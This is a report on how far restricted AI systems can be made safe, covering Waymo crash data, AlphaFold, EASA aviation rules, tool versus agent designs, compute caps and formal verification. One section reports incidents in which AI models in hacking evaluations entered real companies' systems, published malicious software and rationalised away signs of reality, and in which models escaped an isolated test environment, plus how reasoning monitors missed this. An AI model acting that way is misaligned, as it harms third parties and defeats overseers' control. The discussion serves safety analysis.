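Chance can't plausibly explain reductions this large, and they have lasted as the fleet has grown. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent, and the figure was still 96 percent in June 2026. Rear-end crashes fell much less, by 48 percent, perhaps because even a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

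The ranges leave out errors in the comparison itself, which may be larger. Companies have to report even minor collisions, so the IIHS researchers read the reports and decided which ones a reasonable person would have taken to the police. They kept 22 percent of 736 crashes across all companies. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the 68 percent reduction would have been 36 percent. But human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, including many they should report, which makes them look safer than they are.

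Results also varied between cities. In Phoenix, IIHS found a crash rate 76 percent lower than that of human drivers, but in San Francisco it was only 35 percent lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths. Suppose human drivers on these streets were involved in a fatal crash once in every 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have 2.7 such crashes on average, but it would have a 7 percent chance of having none. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

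The operating domain also limits the conclusion. The cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22 percent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cities where the cars now operate get hardly any snow. The newspaper also notes that the cars often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

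Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. They show that the fleet as a whole has had fewer crashes, but they can't be used to bound the crash rate of the version installed last week. Waymo relies on tests before each release for that. For other companies, even the overall rate is unknown, because they don't have to publish the miles they drive and IIHS could find mileage only for Waymo.

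### Protein structures with a confidence score

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is restricted in both its task and its output. The 2021 version takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns a three-dimensional position for each atom. It can't send a message or run an experiment, so a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it.

AlphaFold has been very useful for its narrow task of predicting protein structures. At a blind competition in 2020, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly three for the next best method. A public database holds more than 200 million of its predictions, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

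AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Across human proteins, about 58 percent of amino acids score above 70 and 36 percent above 90. Biologists can trust the high-scoring parts more and treat the rest as guesses, or as a sign that those parts of the protein have no fixed shape. The score is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the network learned to produce it from known structures. In *Nature Methods* in 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10 percent of the highest-confidence predictions.

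The system's wide use doesn't show how often it is wrong on unfamiliar proteins, because laboratories check only some of its predictions and don't choose them at random. Researchers can accept this because an experiment can catch a mistake before anyone makes a drug, but there is no time for such a check when a system is controlling an aircraft or a taxi.

### What aviation regulators ask of learned components

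The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in working out how a learned component could be approved. Most of what follows is still guidance or proposed rules, not law.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers have frozen by the time of approval and excludes those that keep learning in flight. Freezing a model means that the evidence about it still applies to the system people fly. Waymo's combined record lacks that link between the evidence and the system in use.

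The applicant must also state an operational domain for the whole system and a matching design domain for the learned part. For a collision-avoidance network, the design domain might list the ranges of distance, speed and angle the network may receive. In its 2026 summary of the approach, EASA asks for evidence that the system works safely and reliably within the declared domain. The evidence includes precise requirements, tests of robustness, monitoring in service, control over changes, and checks that the training data are sound and representative.

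These steps produce documented tests and statistics. None of them is a formal guarantee, although an applicant could include one. Stating the domain at least makes clear which conditions the evidence has to cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines a domain for PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables, in more detail than earlier attempts for the same use.

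EASA's first formal proposal covers systems that assist a person or work with one as a team, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It applies to models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA has left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, so the proposal does not yet cover language-model agents or many of the learned controllers that researchers have put behind shields.

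### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking skills in exercises where the model has to find secret information on another machine. The models' instructions described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected to the internet, so a restriction it had relied on was missing.

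Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

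The sentence in the instructions described a restriction but did not impose it, so it could only influence what the models believed, and in this case it gave them a false belief. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. Isolation is an action restriction, so it would have worked whatever the models believed.

An accurate sentence might not have been enough either. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but changed its assessment after studying them more closely. Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run and made that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the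 exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a thousand runs at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. A new type of automated monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on it.

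Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, monitor the run as it happens, and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.

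An enforced boundary can also fail. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking the connection before each run would have exposed Anthropic's mistake, but finding a flaw like OpenAI's takes a deliberate search. So Anthropic also wants its partners to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection, before the real tests begin.

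## Whether restricted systems can do enough of the work people want from AI

An aircraft's collision-avoidance table and a driverless taxi each do one job, in conditions that their developers chose. People also want AI to do office work, write software and carry out research, and it is much less clear how much of that work restricted systems could do. Nobody can measure this directly, because most of the proposed systems don't exist yet. The evidence consists of arguments and expert judgement, which are weaker than a proof or a service record and go out of date quickly. ARIA, which funded the gatekeeper design, dropped part of its plan within two years because general-purpose AI had improved faster than it expected.

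### Tools and services

In 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, expected advanced AI systems to be general agents that pursue goals on their own. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that developers were more likely to build "tool AI". A tool answers questions and recommends actions, but has no large effect on the world unless a person knowingly acts on its advice. Google Maps, for example, finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

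This is an action restriction in which a person must approve each action. It works well for a route, because a driver can see that a road is closed, but badly if the tool recommends 10,000 lines of code and the user runs them unread. The user has then approved an action without knowing what it is, so Karnofsky's condition no longer holds.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI tools could together be as useful as a general agent. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and computing power. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can keep taking on new kinds of work. If engineers were designing a bridge, one service could propose plans, another could calculate the loads, and a third could search for ways the bridge might collapse. None of the three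 would need a goal that lasts beyond its task, and the engineers would choose among the results.

Dividing the work also makes some of it checkable. The load calculation for a bridge can be checked against a specification, even though there is no specification for "a good bridge." But Drexler doesn't prove a theorem about the whole collection of services, so any guarantee would have to come from the individual services and the software that connects them.

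### Bounded AI and limits on computing power

The Bounded AI proposal of 2025 is meant for a world in which people have neither paused AI development nor learned to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. It rests on the conjecture that a system could be strong enough in a few areas to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, yet too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. Bounded AI calls this range of capabilities the Goldilocks zone. A drug-research system, for example, needs to know chemistry but not politics, and without knowledge of society it would be badly equipped to manipulate people outside the laboratory.

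The developer would state how large the system's effects may be inside its domain and outside it, and how reliably people can interrupt them in each case. For the drug system, the developer might accept a wasted month of experiments inside the domain but would let no design leave the laboratory's server without a chemist's approval. The less sure the developer is about what the system can do, the more the plan relies on people interrupting it. Relying on interruption assumes that people will notice a harm while they can still stop it.

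It is uncertain whether the Goldilocks zone exists for much of the work people want. Proponents point to AlphaFold, which is good evidence that it exists for predicting protein structures. They also cite general models of early 2025 that answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. This is weak evidence, because developers didn't choose those gaps in ability and the next model may not have them. Proponents warn that helpful abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones in fields such as medical research and psychotherapy. They also rule out automating AI safety research as a whole, because nobody understands the subject well enough to bound the effects, but they would allow automating subtasks whose results people can check.

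Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more political version in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would let developers build tools that have at most two of the three. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow. Governments would enforce the line partly by capping computation, at 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second to run one. (A system running at the second cap would take about 116 days to perform as many operations as the first cap allows.)

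Inspectors could enforce a cap of this kind by tracking chips, without understanding the model. The cap guarantees nothing about what a model below it will do, and it protects less as methods improve. If a dangerous ability requires 10^28 operations today and better methods halve that figure every year, developers could build a model with that ability under the cap in a little over three years, unless governments lowered the cap.

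### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but pursue no goals in the world. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data and give each a probability. The other would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, set out to build it.

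Such a system could help researchers, and it could also act as a guardrail for an agent. Suppose an agent wants to raise the temperature in a chemical plant, and the Scientist AI has three theories of how the plant would respond:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of serious harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1 percent. A gate that rejects anything above 1 percent would block the action, but would allow it if it used only the most likely theory. If the system had not included theory C, its estimate would have been about 0.13 percent, and the gate would have allowed the action. The gate is guaranteed to enforce its threshold, but the protection it gives depends on learned probabilities, as with the shields that rely on a learned estimate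 of risk.

Someone can build an agent out of a predictor even if the predictor has no goals. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some result, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same thousands of times a day. To keep the whole system non-agentic, its operator has to restrict that program as well as the predictor.

### Limits on the reasoning process

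Another proposal from 2025 would restrict how a system thinks. Its rules might cap the number of abstract concepts in a plan, limit how far the plan's effects may spread, or allow only short plans with little impact. The proposal gives the example of a chess program that looks several moves ahead. A programmer who knows where the code generates moves can remove every move that sacrifices the queen, even without understanding how the program scores positions.

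This would be a model restriction, and it would be powerful if it worked, because it would apply whatever the system's goals were. It would also make the chess program miss every win that requires giving up the queen. But a large neural network learns its own way of planning, and nobody knows where in its weights to put such a rule. The proposal assumes that all general intelligences share a small number of parts, such as a model of the world and a procedure for searching through plans. Its proponents have yet to identify those parts, devise a formal language for describing them, or find a set of limits that would rule out catastrophe. They have not yet built a system to test or proved a theorem.

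### Why agents may win the competition

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that even if tools are safer, people will replace them with agents. One reason is that agents are faster. Suppose a job takes 200 actions, and the system needs two seconds for each. An agent finishes in under seven minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the job takes an hour and 47 minutes. If people still do a fifth of the work in a job, even infinitely fast tools can make it at most five times faster.

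Branwen's other reason is that acting improves thinking. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and which calculation to spend more time on, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. So an agent may become better even at the tasks a tool was built for.

The argument about speed applies mainly to restrictions that need a person. A solver like the one in Wu and colleagues' gate, which took 0.44 milliseconds on average, would add less than a tenth of a second to the 200 actions. Automatic gates have other drawbacks, since someone must write the rules and the gate may block useful actions, as CaMeL's policies did. As for learning, developers can let a system explore freely in a simulator or behind a shield, then freeze it and restrict what it does once it is in use.

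The strength of the competition depends on who pays for failures. Suppose an unrestricted agent saves a company £10 per task but causes one additional accident in every 10,000 tasks. The agent is worth using if an accident costs less than £100,000. If the company pays only a tenth of the damage and strangers bear the rest, it gains from the agent until the damage reaches £1 million. Aguirre therefore wants developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence to face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without negligence. Aviation regulators go further and keep a cheaper system out of the market until its maker produces the evidence they require.

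Branwen's argument is most convincing for work in which mistakes do little harm or mostly harm other people, which includes much office work and a good deal of online fraud. It also applies to developers. A critic of Bounded AI objected that even if restricted systems were very valuable, other groups would keep building stronger ones. A proponent replied that what people think worth the risk depends partly on which kinds of AI are available, and that a good alternative might change their view. That is possible, but no design can guarantee how people will behave.

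### Narrow parts in an unrestricted whole

Restrictions on the parts of a system may not carry over to the whole system. Suppose one service can read customer records but can't send anything, while another can send emails but can't read the records. If a developer feeds the first service's output to the second, the pair can email the records to a stranger. Drexler's collection of services would contain thousands of such connections. Proponents of Bounded AI accept this, and note that a model can gain abilities when a developer puts it inside agent software and lose some when a monitor watches its reasoning.

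People can also combine permitted answers. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would give up on an unfamiliar one. An AI system explains the unfamiliar design to them, interprets logs and adapts code. Each request could come from an honest engineer, so a gate that examines requests separately approves all three, and the group breaks into the system.

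For software, the answer is to restrict the connections between components. If every customer record carries a label and the email service refuses data with that label, the records can't leak through the service however the developer connects the two. Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem covers this kind of rule for programs of any size written in their language. Similarly, a limit on the running total stops small transfers from adding up to a large one.

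These methods work only for connections that pass through the software. An employee can still copy text from one window to another, and the hackers could ask three companies one question each. A guarantee about a whole collection therefore needs a boundary around everything that can exchange information. Such a boundary is realistic inside a pump or a bank's payment system, but not across the internet.

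### When each system obeys and people are still worse off

Großmann's main argument is that alignment, meaning that an AI system acts in accordance with human intentions or values, does not carry over from one system to a group of systems, or from a group to the society that contains it. The same applies to a property proved about a single system, so someone has to establish safety again at each level.

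Großmann illustrates this with predictive policing, citing Ensign and colleagues (2018). In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol records ten crimes a day wherever it goes. The records start at 11 crimes in one district and 10 in the other, and software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime. After 30 days, the records show 311 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. A verifier could prove that the software follows its specification, and every entry in the records is true, but the totals make the first district appear to have far more crime than the second.

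Other harms come from volume. Submitting comments to a public consultation used to take enough effort to keep the numbers manageable. If 10,000 people each have an agent limited to five comments a day, an office that can read 2,000 a day could receive 50,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of agents did worse on ethical criteria than single agents, although every model had the same safety training. Großmann concedes that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

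Some guarantees that hold for each system also hold for all of them together, such as a dose limit that every insulin pump on a ward enforces for itself. The guarantees that don't carry over this way concern quantities the systems share, such as a reader's time or a district's police. An institution can often restrict the shared quantity directly. The consultation office could accept one comment per verified person, and the police could send some patrols at random so that their records stay comparable. These are also action restrictions, but the people who receive the outputs apply them.

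That reply works once somebody has recognised the danger. Großmann warns that people in a changing society often can't list the dangers in advance, and that waiting for a complete technical solution delays other measures. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring and institutions that can respond quickly, but accepts that narrow objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. So the argument doesn't weaken the case for a verified pump or firewall, but it counts against the hope that a world full of verified systems would be safe for that reason alone.

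### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is one test of whether specialised systems can keep up with general ones. The programme included £18 million for a dedicated team to develop the machine learning needed for the gatekeeper design, but ARIA stopped selecting the team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple writes that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected. A specialised team therefore seemed much less valuable to him, because general models would probably soon acquire most of the abilities it was meant to develop.

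This counts against training special AI systems for a job that general ones are about to master, but not against restricting which outputs take effect, because the plan still includes the proof check. Dalrymple expects general models to supply the proofs, and argues that a trusted proof-checking kernel is harder for them to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof must cover every case.

The programme used to concentrate on controlling physical machines, but now puts more into mathematical tools for software, hardware and groups of agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. One reason was that researchers find out sooner whether something works in software than in a physical plant. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme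 thesis*, one part of the revised programme makes long-term bets on the mathematical tools, and the other pays teams to apply current AI to real problems.

One of the funded projects is Keystone, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the project aims to build software that runs language models for many customers, with machine-checked guarantees that, for example, one customer's queries stay isolated from another's on the same processor. ARIA called for these projects on the assumption that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Keystone's guarantees would cover the software around the language model and would hold whatever text the model produced.

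### Proteins designed by a general model

General and specialised models could also share a job. For example, a general-purpose model could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models help supply the amino acid sequences and choose the candidates. A laboratory might then make the proteins and find that 11 percent bind to their targets.

Both sides of the dispute could cite such a result as support. The general model would have taken over the part of the job that needs judgement, as Branwen's argument predicts, and would use narrow systems as tools. But the narrow systems would still be useful, and their contribution would make it hard to tell how well the general model could do alone.

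The example also shows why some work doesn't need a restricted model: a laboratory can catch mistakes before anyone relies on them, as with AlphaFold's predictions. If each design independently has the assumed 11 percent chance of success, testing 26 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. But the test only checks for binding, not for every later use. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a harmless protein interaction, which later turns out to be very similar to one that a new pathogen relies on. Tests at the time couldn't have included the pathogen because nobody knew about it.

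### What specialists want built, and what they can specify

Surveys of informed people are useful where nobody has measurements. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible work on AI security. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI ranked first in importance, permission frameworks for AI agents third, and formal verification of security properties ninth. A shared library of security resources ranked first in cost-effectiveness, and neither permission frameworks nor formal verification made the top six.

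The participants therefore thought both kinds of restriction important, but saw cheaper ways to start improving security. The sample is small, and the ranking concerns security rather than how much useful work a restricted agent could do. Gekker and colleagues disclose commercial interests. One of them co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents and might gain from the recommendations on permissions and formal verification. Independent reviewers at the research institute RAND checked whether such interests had influenced the paper.

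Specialists in formal methods disagree more sharply about how much software anyone can specify. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post that favours spending heavily on such proofs, says that working out what existing software is supposed to do is an enormous problem. Much of that knowledge is in old emails and bug reports, and even the people who run a program may not know everything it does. Mike Dodds, who works on this problem, titled his 2025 essay for the research company Galois *Specifications Don't Exist*.

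In the comments on the forum post, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala replied that old code won't matter much in the long run. If a nuclear plant's control software reflects the intuitions of engineers who have since retired, he would have AI redesign the whole plant around a simpler specification, "produce electricity safely", instead of reconstructing the requirements for that one component. But "safely" would then have to cover the physics of the entire plant, which requires a much larger world model. Hospitals and banks also can't wait for a complete redesign before they fix their current software.

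Another commenter gave the easier example of a sandbox. Nobody can write a full specification of Linux, but one for a sandbox can be as short as "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". Rules like this don't depend on what the software is for, so one rule can apply to many programs. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. That averages almost 1.5 million lines of proof per library, far more than people could have written or read. This is strong evidence that AI has removed much of the labour from this kind of proof, but we can infer little from it about rules that depend on a program's purpose, such as paying each pensioner the right amount.

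### Which applications fit

How well a restricted system suits an application depends largely on whether people can state the task precisely, check an output before it takes effect, model the environment, and limit how long the system runs. Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in another. Protein designers have a poor model of the body, but they can test a design before they use it. A self-driving taxi can't undo a turn, so its developer needs either a good model of traffic or a very large number of miles of driving.

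A limit on duration is often the easiest of the four limits to impose, but it has to cover how long the system's effects last as well as how long it runs. A medication adviser might answer one question and stop after a few seconds, but the patient may follow the advice for years.

The table applies these tests to eleven kinds of work, starting with those that allow the strongest guarantees. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence from each field.

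| Application | Can people specify the task? | Can they check the output first? | Can they model the environment? | Can they bound the duration? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, in a formal language | Yes, with a proof kernel | No model needed | Yes, one proof at a time | Very good fit. The AI system can search freely, because people use only the checked proof. |
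| Sandboxes and firewalls | Yes, with short rules | Yes, with a proof | Mostly; the hardware must match its description | No need, if the rule holds at every step | Very good fit. The rules are simple and apply to many programs. |
| Charging a battery on a power line | Yes, with a load limit | Yes, with arithmetic | Yes, with a cautious range and a meter | Yes, an hour at a time | Good fit. A fallback can stop the charging if demand leaves the range. |
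| Screening DNA orders | Yes for listed sequences, no for unknown dangers | Yes, by comparison | No model needed for the list | Yes, one order at a time | Good fit for known pathogens. A new one can pass. |
| Choosing insulin doses | Yes for dose limits, roughly for good control | Yes for the dose, no for its effect | Only roughly, because patients differ | Partly; insulin acts for hours | Good fit for limiting doses. Claims about patients' health need statistics. |
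| Refunds and customer records | Yes for amounts and permissions, no for fairness | Mostly, against the database | Yes for the database, no for the customer | Yes, one request at a time | Good fit for small, reversible changes. People should handle disputes. |
| Designing proteins | Yes for binding, partly for safety | Yes, in a laboratory | Poorly | Yes, one batch at a time | Good fit for suggestions, even from a general model. Testing comes before use. |
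| Driving taxis in mapped areas | Partly | Only against predictions | Roughly | Yes, one trip at a time | Possible with strong statistics. Nobody can prove that a trip will be safe. |
| Replacing old business software | Often not | Only against the requirements people recover | Partly | Yes, if they replace one part at a time | Poor fit as a whole. Security rules for individual parts are provable. |
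| Open-ended medical advice | No | Only if a clinician reads it | No | Yes for the conversation, no for its effects | Poor fit. A system limited to approved answers is safer but helps with fewer problems. |
| Running AI safety research without supervision | No | Slowly and unreliably | No | Only by stopping unfinished work | Unsuitable. Subtasks such as proofs belong at the top of the table. |
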